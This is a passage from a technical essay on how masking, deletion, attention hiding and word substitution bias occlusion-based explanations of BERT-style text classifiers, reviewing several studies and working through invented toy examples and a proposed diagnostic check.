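A shift in the vectors is weak evidence of bias, though. A neutral placeholder would also move them, because the network would be representing a text with less information. Like MaSF, this measurement shows that the inputs are unusual, but it doesn't measure their effect on the labels.

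### Why such scores cannot rank models

Other researchers had used this kind of test to compare models and suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT because it scored lower. Crothers and colleagues reject the comparison because a text whose label never changes receives the worst possible score, however good the explanation is. Deleting words from a harmless comment does not make it toxic, so the model should keep the label. RoBERTa therefore scores poorly on Wikipedia for behaviour that most users would want. Crothers and colleagues propose calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking", a more accurate name than faithfulness or interpretability.

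Their experiments with adversarial training provide stronger evidence. In this training, a developer adds texts with small changes that had fooled the classifier. On unaltered texts from Civil Comments, BERT's fidelity rose from 10.3 to 80.5 after training with one type of attack and to 32.1 with another. RoBERTa's rose from 5.0 to 86.9 with the second type. If fidelity measured how well an explanation method describes a classifier, it would be odd for a change in the training texts to improve the same method's score so much and so unevenly. The jumps are easier to explain by a change in how the classifiers respond to placeholders.

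Crothers and colleagues still consider these measures meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. That is safer than comparing across models, because at least the same model processes the placeholder each time. The comparison can still be unfair, since one explanation may select words where the placeholder itself changes the prediction a lot and another may not.

### Black squares and zeroed genes

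Jain and colleagues, who named missingness bias in their 2022 work on images, wrote that words can easily be removed from text, unlike parts of a picture. They divided pictures into 16-by-16-pixel squares and blacked some out. They measured the shift towards mazes and crossword puzzles, and also whether a changed prediction was still related to the picture. For the second measurement, they used a hierarchy of concepts in which a dog is closer to a wolf than to a carton. With a quarter of the picture blacked out, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the old ones.

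They then made LIME explanations with eight fill colours and compared the highest-scoring regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the regions agreed little more than randomly chosen ones, even though the classifier and the picture were the same and only the fill colour changed. A similar test for text would compare explanations of the same document made with the mask token, [UNK] and the padding token.

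In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) studied a model closer to BERT, a transformer with 50 million parameters that reads DNA six letters at a time. They had fine-tuned it to classify sequences by source organism into four broad groups, 55 phyla and 1,878 genera. To hide a token, they multiplied its vector by a number between 0 and 1, so a fully hidden token became a vector of zeros.

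They reasoned that an empty sequence should give every class the same probability, since "inputting nothing should not result in any classification", but the fully hidden sequence did not. They attributed this to mean pooling, in which the classifier averages the final vectors of all the tokens instead of using the CLS vector. The network's layers add learned constants, so a zero vector generally does not stay zero, and every position contributes to the average. To correct this, they multiplied the final vectors by the same mask before averaging.

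Under empty-document neutrality, however, a classifier should give an empty sequence roughly the class frequencies in the data, rather than 25% for each class. Of the 5.18 million sequences, 50% came from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), 35% from bacteria, 10% from archaea and 4% from viruses. The uneven output may therefore have been partly correct, but Berman and colleagues do not report the probabilities they got.

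They also state that classifiers built on the CLS token, as BERT's usually are, do not need the remedy, but they give no figures for this. Even if it holds for zero vectors, it may not hold for the mask token, which is a learned vector with a meaning of its own.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

These problems carry over to the standard tests of explanations. Suppose an explanation highlights a set $R$ of words in document $x$. Comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction when these words go, has a counterpart in sufficiency, the drop when everything else goes:

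$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_c(x) - p_c(x_R)$$

Here $x_{\setminus R}$ is the document without the highlighted words and $x_R$ the document with only those words. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the classifier needed the words, and low sufficiency, because they were enough by themselves. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, give both formulas, averaged over a collection. (Their prose swaps the two descriptions, but the formulas are the usual ones.)

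If the explanation consists of a single word and both it and the test use the mask token, comprehensiveness is simply the occlusion score:

$$p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\setminus \{i\}}) = s_i$$

The word with the highest occlusion score then has the highest comprehensiveness by definition, even if the mask token caused the entire change in the prediction. Occlusion therefore always passes this test, so passing is not evidence that its scores measure the effect of the words rather than the mask.

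When more than one word is masked, the agreement is no longer automatic, but the bias remains. In the earlier invented review, the classifier's log-odds for "positive" were 2.0, and the mask's own effect varied by position. "Great" and "fine" had the largest effects of their own, but occlusion ranked "the" above "fine". If the effects add up, masking "great" and "fine" lowers the log-odds by 2.1 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.48, while masking "great" and "the" lowers the log-odds by 2.5 and the probability to 0.38. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.41 for the right pair and 0.50 for the wrong one, so the test repeats the ranking error that the masks caused.

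Measuring sufficiency requires much heavier masking, because only the highlighted words remain. In the film-review phrase, for example, integrated gradients ranked "words" as least important, but the probability of "positive" was still 94.8% with only "words" visible. The sufficiency of "words" is therefore 0.991 − 0.948, or 0.04, which is nearly perfect.

In an extreme case, LIME's top regions for Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 did no better than random ones. Masking regions that LIME had chosen for a ResNet-50 trained from a different seed, or even for a different kind of network, also changed the predictions about equally fast.

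Another possible test is to change the words one at a time and check whether the changes in confidence match the explanation's ranking. Crothers and colleagues see the same danger here, because this test resembles an explanation method itself, so one explanation would only be used to validate another. A more independent test requires some knowledge of what the classifier relies on. One approach, which Madsen and colleagues credit to Bastings and colleagues, is to plant a misleading clue in the training data and check whether the explanations identify it. For example, a developer could add an invented agency name to most of the sports articles, confirm that the classifier has learned to depend on it, and see whether masking ranks it first.

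### Explanations of a classifier with nothing to explain

Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers on labels unrelated to the texts. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, in one case only full stops and commas. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT with ten random seeds each and recorded which position an explanation ranked highest. Since no position mattered for the labels, an unbiased method should rank each of the 20 positions highest about equally often.

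Unevenness is scored from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. LIME, which hides words, scored between 0.15 and 0.24 on the three artificial collections with BERT, and between 0.03 and 0.12 with ModernBERT. The preferred positions also changed from one seed to another.

The placeholder doesn't explain all of this unevenness, because the plain gradient method hides no words and its choices were even more uneven, between 0.39 and 0.53 with BERT. A network trained on random labels may also develop real preferences for certain positions. The experiment is a reason to repeat any measurement with several seeds, since a pattern in one trained model may be absent from the next.

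### A check anyone can run

None of the studies above reports how the average probability of each label changes when mask tokens replace words in a BERT classifier's input. Sridhar and colleagues measured shifts between labels in text, but they used the chatbot model Llama-3.1-8B and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". Anyone with a classifier and about a thousand documents not used in training can measure the shift directly.

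1. Run the classifier on the complete documents and average the probabilities of each class. These averages are the reference.
2. Make documents that contain only mask tokens, for example 10, 50, 200 and 500 of them, between the usual opening and closing tokens. Each length takes a single run. Compare the result with the reference or, if length and topic are related, with the average for complete documents of similar length.
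3. Mask random words in the complete documents, first one word each, then 10%, 25%, 50% and 90% of them. Mask all the pieces of a split word together, and do not merge neighbouring masks into one. Repeat this with a few different random selections and average the probabilities of each class at each rate.
4. Fine-tune the classifier again with at least four other random seeds and repeat the first three steps. List the results separately, because a shift of +0.2 in one model and −0.2 in another would average to zero.

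The second step tests empty-document neutrality, and the third tests class-balance neutrality. Both use average probabilities, which avoids the false alarms caused by counting only the top class. With three random selections at each of the five rates, a thousand documents take 16,000 runs per model, about as many as it takes to explain forty 400-word articles by masking one word at a time.

Invented results for a news classifier might look like this:

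| Input | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete articles | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% of words masked | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 50% masked | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 90% masked | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Only mask tokens | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

The differences at the 10% masking rate could be chance. If masking changes the probability for single documents with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over a thousand documents has a standard error of about 0.01. The shift towards Sci/Tech at higher rates is far too large to be chance. One-word scores for this classifier may still be usable, but Shapley values are not comparable between topics. They add up to 0.33 for a Sci/Tech article with a probability of 0.95, and to 0.90 for a Sports article with the same probability. With a neutral mask token, both totals would be 0.70.

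Errors that cancel out across documents would escape these averages. The same runs allow a stricter test, which needs no second BERT to suggest words for the gaps. If the mask token has missing-word neutrality, then for any masked output $q$

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p_c(X) \mid p_c(X_{\setminus M}) = q\,\bigr] = q$$

because the masked output is then already the average over everything the hidden words could be. In practice, one collects all the masked documents that received, say, between 0.70 and 0.80 for Sports and averages the classifier's outputs for their complete versions. That average should also lie between 0.70 and 0.80. The real documents supply the hidden words in the proportions in which they occur, so no language model has to estimate them.

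The altered toy classifier for the film and plot reviews passed both looser tests but fails this one. It gave 0.30 to "[MASK] film", whereas its outputs for the complete versions, "great film" and "dull film", average 0.55. Opposite errors can still cancel out among documents that receive the same masked output. Grouping the documents further, by length or by a word that remains visible, exposes some of these errors. Neither the groups nor the choice of words to mask may depend on the hidden words.

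## Deleting, hiding or replacing the word instead

Replacing a word with the mask token is one way to remove it from a document. Other methods delete the word, block BERT's attention to it, set its vector to zero, replace it with another special token, or try other words in its place. Each method gives the classifier a different input, which can affect the prediction in ways unrelated to the removed word.

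### What the classifier receives

Deleting "goalkeeper" from the earlier example leaves "The signed a new contract with the club on Friday." The deletion breaks the grammar and moves every later word up one position. Other deletions leave the text grammatical. Removing "good" from "A good film" leaves "A film", and removing "not" from "The film is not good" leaves a sentence with the opposite meaning.

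A classifier may treat broken grammar as evidence for a class. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a sentiment classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly classifies "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Deleting a word from this sentence usually breaks the grammar and lowers the probability of "positive", so nearly every word appears to matter. In a negative review, breaking the grammar doesn't change the prediction, so no word appears to matter. The problem is probably milder for a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2, whose training texts include many phrases as well as full sentences.

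Attention hiding leaves the text as it is. The program sets the other tokens' attention weights for "goalkeeper" to zero and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. If it does this in every layer, no information from the word reaches the CLS vector. The visible words keep their original position vectors, which leaves a gap between "The" and "signed" that the network could detect. Normally, the only hidden tokens in BERT's input are the padding at the end of short texts.

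When a word's embedding is replaced with a zero vector, BERT still adds the position and segment vectors and rescales the sum to a standard size. The input at that position is therefore a full-sized vector that represents no word, a kind of input BERT did not receive in pretraining or fine-tuning.

The unknown-word token does occur in ordinary text, and this can be a disadvantage. The original BERT's tokenizer turns many emoji into [UNK], so a classifier fine-tuned on tweets may have learned to associate the token with whatever mood the emoji expressed. The padding token has no such associations, but BERT normally hides it from attention, which makes a visible one in mid-sentence unfamiliar. (Some papers call replacement with the padding token "zero" because it is number 0 in the vocabulary. It is not the same as a vector of zeros.)

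Replacing the word with another gives a complete sentence, such as "The striker signed a new contract" or "The singer signed a new contract", with no sign that a word is missing. But the new word is also evidence for the classifier. "Singer" counts against Sports more than leaving the person's occupation unstated would. One substitute is therefore not enough to measure the original word's effect, and methods of this kind average the classifier's outputs over many substitutes.

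### Five replacements compared

Hase and colleagues compared five of these methods. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell with each method: mask tokens, attention hiding, deletion, zero vectors, and substitutes sampled from a pretrained model. Because the choice of tokens did not depend on the method, they attribute differences in accuracy to the method used.

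The mask token and attention hiding did best. The table shows the largest lead the better of the two had over the third-best method.

| Classifier | Collection | Largest lead, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT | SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 4.72 |

All four p-values are below 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain any of these leads. Some other gaps were wider. Zero vectors and mask tokens differed by up to 10.45 points with BERT on SST-2, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention hiding with RoBERTa on the same dataset. Substitutes were regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. For classifiers fine-tuned in the ordinary way, Hase and colleagues recommend either the mask token or attention hiding.

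This is the strongest evidence in favour of the mask token, because it comes from 40 trained classifiers and the share of missing words was in the range that LIME and Shapley values require. A developer who has to remove half of a document's words from an ordinary BERT's input has good reason to prefer masks to zero vectors.

The result for substitutes is less reliable. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues made ten random selections of tokens to remove from each text and took the majority prediction. Even with 80% of the tokens removed, each token had an 89% chance of remaining in at least one of the ten versions ($1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$). Substitutes take over ten times as long to compute, so the researchers made only one selection per text, leaving a single version with 80% of the original tokens missing.

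Hase and colleagues' formula for substitutes may also have distorted the average. It samples texts according to their probability and then, taken literally, multiplies each output by that probability again. If two fillings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, sampling draws the first twice as often, and the extra weight makes it count four times as much in total. They tested 10, 25, 50 and 100 samples and were surprised that 10 worked best, though by a small margin. Double weighting might explain this, since a few probable texts would dominate the average however many samples the program drew.

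### Accuracy rewards a good guess

In theory, no method should be more accurate than substitutes. If the classifier's probabilities are correct and the substitutes have the right weights, the average output is the true probability of each label given the visible words, so choosing the most probable label gives the highest possible accuracy. The poor result must therefore come from inaccurate weights or probabilities, too few samples, or the single selection of tokens.

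A mask token with missing-word neutrality would produce the same average and should also be accurate. As with fully masked texts, though, high accuracy doesn't establish that the mask token is neutral. Suppose a gap in a film review has a 60% chance of being "great" and a 40% chance of being "dull", and the classifier gives the two completed reviews probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for "positive". With a neutral mask, the classifier would output the weighted average, 0.59. If it instead treated the mask as the likelier word, it would output 0.95. Both outputs lead to the same label and therefore the same accuracy. But if the original word was "great", its occlusion score would be 0.36 with the neutral mask and zero with the other.

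BERT can often make such a guess. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) masked single words and checked whether a pretrained BERT's first choice was the original word. It was in 49% of cases on SST (the collection of film-review sentences from which SST-2 derives), 59% on SNLI, and 65% on MultiRC, which asks questions about passages of around 300 tokens. These guesses may help explain why masks preserve accuracy so well.

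### Averaging over the possible words

The averages that define missing-word neutrality can also replace the mask. Kim and colleagues compute these averages with a second BERT and call the method input marginalization.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so the exact average would take 30,522 runs of the classifier for each position. Kim and colleagues skip every word whose probability is below a threshold $\sigma$ and rescale the other weights:

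$$\bar p_c(x,i) \approx \frac{\sum_{w \in V_\sigma} P(w \mid \text{rest of } x)\; p_c(x_{i \to w})}{\sum_{w \in V_\sigma} P(w \mid \text{rest of } x)}$$

where $V_\sigma$ is the set of words above the threshold. At 0.00001, an average of 791 words remained per position, and the scores correlated with the exact ones at 0.9999. At 0.001, only 33 words remained and the correlation was still 0.9928. A 400-word article with similar numbers of candidates would take about 316,000 runs at the lower threshold and 13,000 at the higher one. Masking takes 401.

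The weights given to the replacement words matter more than the number of replacements. Weighting the entire vocabulary equally failed to produce an accurate explanation, and weighting each word by how common it is was still misleading. Even with weights from the pretrained BERT, "film" and "movie" scored high in reviews, though neither word should indicate much about sentiment. The method overstates how much "film" adds when the language model underestimates how likely the word is in a film review. After Kim and colleagues trained this language model to fill gaps in the reviews, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

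Harbecke and Alt developed a closely related method the same year. Their score is $p_c(x) - \bar p_c(x,i)$, a difference in probabilities instead of log-odds. They estimate the average, $\bar p_c(x,i)$, by drawing 100 words for each position from a pretrained BERT. One of their examples is "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier labels negative with near certainty. The table groups the 16 most frequent substitutes for "forced", which account for 43 of the 100 draws.

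| Substitutes | Draws | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1.00 |
| cold, low, old, quiet, yes | 11 | 1.00 |
| young | 2 | 0.99 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.07 |
| warm, beautiful, nice, perfect, real, sweet, wonderful | 16 | below 0.01 |

To average over these draws, one multiplies each probability by the number of draws and divides the total by 43:

$$\frac{9 + 11 + 2 \times 0.99 + 2 \times 0.63 + 3 \times 0.07 + 16 \times 0.00}{43} \approx 0.55$$

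The score of "forced" is therefore about 0.45. The word did not get a high score when Harbecke and Alt deleted it or replaced it with the unknown-word token.

Both results make sense. Without "forced", the sentence still calls the film condescending, so it stays negative. Replacing "forced" with "warm" adds praise, which the classifier relies on. Deletion compares "forced" with saying nothing, whereas the average compares it with other words a reviewer might have chosen. The 0.45 therefore doesn't mean that the negative label depended on "forced" being there.

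Across whole datasets, Harbecke and Alt's scores agreed only moderately with deletion scores. The average correlation was 0.60 on MNLI, 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.25 on CoLA, where the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation on CoLA is unsurprising, because deleting a word often changes the correct answer there. A correlation can't establish which method is better, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general way to evaluate explanations. They argue for their method mainly on theoretical grounds, but concede that a language model can produce sentences that are grammatical but make no sense for the task.

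### When the context gives the word away

Pham and colleagues object that averaging over substitutes hides the importance of predictable words. In one of their examples, a film review contains the phrase "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". When "stepping" is masked, BERT gives it a probability of 0.9793 and the next most likely word, "rolling", 0.0050. The average therefore comes almost entirely from the output for the original sentence.

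Let $q$ be the probability of the original word and $m$ the classifier's average output over all the other words. The average over everything is $q\,p_c(x) + (1-q)\,m$, and the score becomes

$$p_c(x) - \bar p_c = (1-q)\,\bigl(p_c(x) - m\bigr)$$

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the score of "stepping" is at most 0.021, even for a classifier that uses no other word. To illustrate this, Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classification layer with random numbers three times. The scores of "stepping" and "stone" stayed near zero each time, although the randomized classifiers' predictions about films were useless. Across all words in SST-2, randomizing the weights reversed the sign of 62% of the scores from substitution and 71% of those from deletion.

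The limit of 0.021 applies to scores in probabilities. Kim and colleagues work in log-odds, where the limit is less strict if the classifier is very confident. Suppose the original probability is 0.999 and the other words would give 0.90 on average. The overall average is 0.997, which is almost unchanged, but the log-odds have fallen by 1.1, more than half the score of "goalkeeper". Predictable words did score near zero in the examples that Pham and colleagues show, but the formula alone does not guarantee this.

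Pham and colleagues consider the insensitivity a major theoretical flaw, but a score near zero correctly measures how little the word adds to its context, as with "League" after "Premier". The score is still useless for finding out which words the classifier used, because a classifier that depends on "stepping" and one that ignores it get the same result. A perfect language model would be just as sure of the word, and a neutral mask token would give the same average, so neither would solve this problem.

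### A test that favoured substitutes

Kim and colleagues supported their method with a test related to comprehensiveness. They replaced a sentence's highest-scoring words one by one, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the falling probability curve. A smaller area means the highest-scoring words matter more. On 700 film-review sentences, the area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for the padding token. BERT supplied both the replacement words in the test and the substitutes in the explanations.

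Pham and colleagues suspected that this favoured the method, so they repeated the test, deleting the words instead. They also added explanations based on deletion, which Kim and colleagues had left out. The table shows the results, where lower is better, with BERT classifiers on SST-2 and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations.

| How the explanation removes words | SST-2, test substitutes words | SST-2, test deletes words | e-SNLI, test substitutes words | e-SNLI, test deletes words |
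|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.492 | 0.473 | 0.282 | 0.391 |
| Padding token | 0.497 | 0.437 | 0.324 | 0.280 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.505 | 0.446 | 0.364 | 0.374 |
| Deletion | 0.507 | 0.424 | 0.333 | 0.251 |

Explanation methods that replace words with substitutes score best when the test also substitutes words. They score worst when the test deletes words, and methods that delete words then score best. These results are experimental evidence of the circularity that lets occlusion pass a comprehensiveness test that removes words the same way occlusion does.

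Another result from Kim and colleagues has a similar weakness. Words that human annotators had marked as neutral in sentiment got an average score of 0.053 with substitutes and 0.175 with the padding token. The lower score doesn't necessarily show that substitutes avoid false alarms, because neutral words such as "of" and "the" are also easy to predict, and averaging lowers the scores of predictable words whether or not the classifier relies on them.

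Pham and colleagues also compared the two methods using a more independent test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They removed the highest-scoring words from every text, trained new classifiers on what was left, and measured the loss in accuracy. On SST-2, the original accuracy was 92.6%. Removing the top 10% of words lowered it to 74.6% when the words were scored by deletion and to 76.2% when they were scored by substitution. Removing random words lowered it only to 89.2%. The difference between the two methods had a p-value of 0.037, but it was the only one of six such comparisons below 0.05. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 26%. ROAR also tests new classifiers, so it shows which words carry information about the label rather than which words the original classifier used.

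Deletion also agreed better than substitution with the words people had highlighted as important. The gap was small on film reviews but large on MultiRC, where the overlap score, from 0 to 1, was 0.23 for deletion and 0.09 for substitution. This agreement is evidence that the explanations are plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to the model.

Pham and colleagues used six metrics and three collections, though not every metric on every collection. They found no evidence that replacing a word is better than deleting it, except on the test that itself uses replacements. I accept that conclusion for one-word scores, but it doesn't cover the mask token, which their comparison left out. Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded the token, arguing that it never appears when a classifier is trained and would obviously be out-of-distribution. Hase and colleagues later found that ordinary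 classifiers handle it better than they handle most of the alternatives.

### One missing word and many

Pham and colleagues think realistic substitutes are unnecessary for one-word scores because deleting one word does little harm. The table shows how many points of accuracy the classifiers lost.

| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
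| One token replaced by BERT's suggestions | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the tokens deleted, as LIME does | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Here too, a small loss of accuracy doesn't rule out a shift in probabilities. But the jump in the last row suggests that substitutes might be more useful for LIME, and Pham and colleagues found that they were. They filled each hidden position in LIME's copies with BERT's most likely word. Under ROAR, where lower accuracy after retraining means a better choice of words, the new explanations were better at every level. After the top 30% of words were removed, the retrained classifiers reached 70.8% with the new explanations and 77.5% with ordinary LIME. The gain was 1.5 points when only the top 10% were removed. Agreement with human highlights did not improve.

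The improvement is somewhat surprising because BERT sometimes puts the original word back. LIME's regression then treats the word as hidden even though the classifier could read it, which should weaken the scores of predictable words. At least under ROAR, the benefit of avoiding badly damaged text seems to have outweighed this error. The comparison was with deletion, so it is still unclear whether replacing half of a document's words with mask tokens would have worked as well.

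### Can BERT recover the missing word?

High accuracy after removal can mean that the classifier copes well with missing words, or that the words weren't fully removed. Suzuki, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) therefore tested the removal methods themselves in *言語モデルに対するトークンのキャンセルアウト手法の比較*, a Japanese comparison. They removed 9,000 tokens from SST-2 and 5,000 from short biographies, each in several ways, and measured the probability that a network trained to predict masked words gave to the original token in that position.

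When a mask token replaced the word, the network recovered either almost all of it or almost nothing. Substitutes weighted by likelihood gave nearly the same pattern, because when BERT gives the original word a high probability, that word is also the main substitute. Zero vectors made the word harder to recover. Hiding the word from attention left it about as easy to recover as if it had not been removed.

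The poor result for attention hiding probably doesn't apply to document classification. Hiding stops other positions from reading a token, but residual connections still carry the token's vector from layer to layer at its own position. Suzuki and colleagues took their prediction from that position. A standard BERT classifier uses only the CLS vector, which the hidden token can't affect.

To make recovery harder, they proposed giving equal weight to BERT's ten most likely words, rather than to the entire vocabulary as in the version that failed for Kim and colleagues. For "stepping", this lowers the weight of the original word from 0.98 to 0.10, so the highest possible score rises from about 0.02 to 0.90. But "a good casting stone" now counts as much as "a good stepping stone". The average therefore no longer estimates what the classifier should output when the word is unknown, so it can't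 serve as the reference for missing-word neutrality.

In their second experiment, they tried to stop a classifier from using gender. They removed names and gendered pronouns from the training biographies, then fine-tuned BERT to choose a person's occupation from a list of 27. In these texts, 91% of the nurses and 10% of the rappers are women. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the classifier correctly classified women than men, and correlated this difference with the share of women in the training data. A high correlation means the classifier has learned the imbalance.

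| Names and pronouns in training | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.838 | 86.1% |
| Zero vector | 0.804 | 86.2% |
| Hidden from attention | 0.796 | 86.3% |
| Mask token | 0.701 | 83.7% |
| Substitutes with equal weight | 0.517 | 80.5% |

For the last row, Suzuki and colleagues made two versions of each biography, usually one with "he" and one with "she", and averaged the predictions. This reduced both the correlation and the accuracy the most. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of useful information about gender.

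The high correlation for hidden pronouns can't come directly from the pronouns if the classifier had no access to them. Suzuki and colleagues point out that words such as "mother" and "husband" remained in the texts. The differences among the first four rows are also uncertain, because each correlation is based on only 27 occupations. If those are a random sample, the 95% interval around 0.838 is about 0.67 to 0.92, which includes the mask token's 0.701.

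If a developer wants a classifier to stop using some information altogether, it matters whether that information can be recovered from the remaining words. But a neutral mask should reflect whatever those words reveal, so recoverability is the wrong test of neutrality.

### A different question for each method

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) avoid choosing a single method in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* by averaging all their results over deletion, attention hiding and the mask token. They test whether removing the highest-scoring word moves the prediction in the direction indicated by the sign of its score. Averaging makes the outcome depend less on any one method, but it can conceal disagreements between them. If deleting a word raises the probability and masking it lowers it, the explanation fails one test and passes the other, and the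 average doesn't show which.

Reporting the results separately is more informative, because the methods answer different questions.

| Replacement | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|
| Deletion | How would the prediction change if the author had left this word out? |
| Attention hiding | How would it change if the classifier could not read this word but the others kept their places? |
| Mask token | How would it change if the input marked the place of a word without giving the word? |
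| Zero vector, unknown-word token or padding token | How does the classifier react to this particular vector in place of the word? |
| Substitutes weighted by likelihood | How much does this word add to what the context already suggests? |
| Likely substitutes with equal weight | How much does the prediction depend on which of several words stands here? |

Some questions about a classifier can be answered without a neutral mask token. To find out whether an article would still be filed under Sports if its author had never mentioned the goalkeeper, an editor should delete the word and repair the grammar by hand. To test whether the classifier depends on a news agency's name, a developer should replace that name with the names of other agencies.

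With a neutral mask token, measuring what a word adds to its context would take one run of the classifier instead of one for every substitute. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train a classifier to treat the mask token as neutral.

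## Training or correcting the classifier so that a mask means a missing word

A developer who wants the mask token to stand for a missing word can put mask tokens into the fine-tuning data. The simplest way is to copy each training article, replace random words in the copy with mask tokens, keep the label, and train on both versions. The loss then depends on the mask token, so the labelled data help determine how the classifier responds to it.

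Suppose 100 such copies all read "The [MASK] signed a new contract with the club on Friday", and 70 of them have the label Sports. The input is the same each time, so the classifier has to give all 100 the same probability $q$ for Sports. If we combine the other topics into one, the average loss is

$$-0.70 \ln q - 0.30 \ln(1-q)$$

This comes to 0.63 at $q = 0.61$ and 0.82 at $q = 0.92$. Its lowest value, 0.61, is at $q = 0.70$, which is the share of Sports labels. In general, if $Y$ is the label and $z$ a masked document, the expected loss for $z$ is

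$$-\sum_k P(Y=k \mid z)\,\ln p_k(z)$$

and it is smallest when $p_k(z) = P(Y=k \mid z)$ for every class. Training therefore pushes the output towards the probability of each label given the visible words.

Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label even when the masked word was the only evidence for it. They argue that the best possible model would base its prediction on the remaining evidence and the fact that something is missing. If "great" is masked in one review and "dull" in another, the two copies can have the same text and opposite labels, and the classifier can only reduce its loss by giving both an intermediate probability.

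Real training sets rarely contain the same masked text twice, so the classifier has to generalize from similar texts and may not learn the right probabilities. Even if it does, those probabilities can differ from the ones that missing-word neutrality requires. In the earlier example, the classifier's own average over the words that could replace "goalkeeper" was 0.75, but here the labels give 0.70. The two agree only if the classifier's outputs for complete documents match the labels on average.

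If a classifier is overconfident on complete articles but not on masked ones, masking can give a score to irrelevant words. Suppose it gives certain complete articles a 0.99 probability of Sports when only 90% of such articles are about sport, but has learned to give their masked copies 0.90. Masking "the" then lowers the output by 0.09, and the word gets that as its score. Overfitting could cause this, because the network receives the same complete article in every pass through the training data but a differently masked copy each time.

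### When the choice of masks gives away the label

The argument also assumes that the program chooses the words to mask without looking at them. Explanations often don't. Take the review "The acting is great, but the opening is slow", which one critic might label positive and another negative. A program that masks the strongest evidence for the label produces two different texts:

- for the positive label, "The acting is [MASK], but the opening is slow"
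- for the negative label, "The acting is great, but the opening is [MASK]"

A classifier trained on such copies could learn that visible criticism next to a mask means a positive review. The choice of which words to mask would then reveal the label, a problem known as label leakage. The classifier would be very accurate on these copies, but the mask token would be far from neutral.

A classifier trained on random masks treats "slow" as evidence for a negative review in the first text, which is correct if the other word is simply missing. So I would not call random masks a mere substitute for the real ones, though Hase and colleagues regard them as a compromise. They write that an exact match would require training on masks chosen by the explanation methods, which could take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the network. They tried using real explanations in the last pass only, but the resulting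 models sometimes got explanation scores similar to those of ordinary models, which they took as a sign that the models were less robust. Masks chosen by an explanation can also leak the label in a way that random ones can't.

One-word scores, LIME and Shapley values do not have this problem, because they mask every word in turn or choose sets at random. Flip sets, beam search, comprehensiveness and sufficiency all select words by their effect, so training on randomly masked copies leaves a different problem for them. There are about $10^{55}$ ways to mask 40 words of a 400-word article, so the classifier has almost certainly never been trained on a copy in which exactly the 40 sports terms are masked.

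### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. They double each training batch by adding a reduced copy of every text, with the same label as the original. Each copy keeps 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the original's tokens, chosen at random.

They tested robustness with BERT on the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, using ten random seeds and four ways of removing words, including the mask token. After Counterfactual Training, accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. The one significant gap they report was 2.23 points, between attention hiding and zero vectors with 80% of tokens removed. A developer who trains a classifier this way can worry much less about which replacement to use, as long as training and explanation use the same one.

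Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, by an average of 0.7 points over six collections. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.46 points on Evidence Inference, a collection of long documents with questions, to a gain of 0.06 on FEVER, which pairs claims with documents. These figures come from the best of ten seeds for each collection, and the models were trained with attention hiding rather than mask tokens.

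Explanation scores often got worse. The table compares two methods on SNLI and on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the best, while integrated gradients does not search. Scores are in percentage points of probability, and lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Collection | Method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, Counterfactual | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, Counterfactual |
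|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SNLI | Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ | Random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 20.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 |

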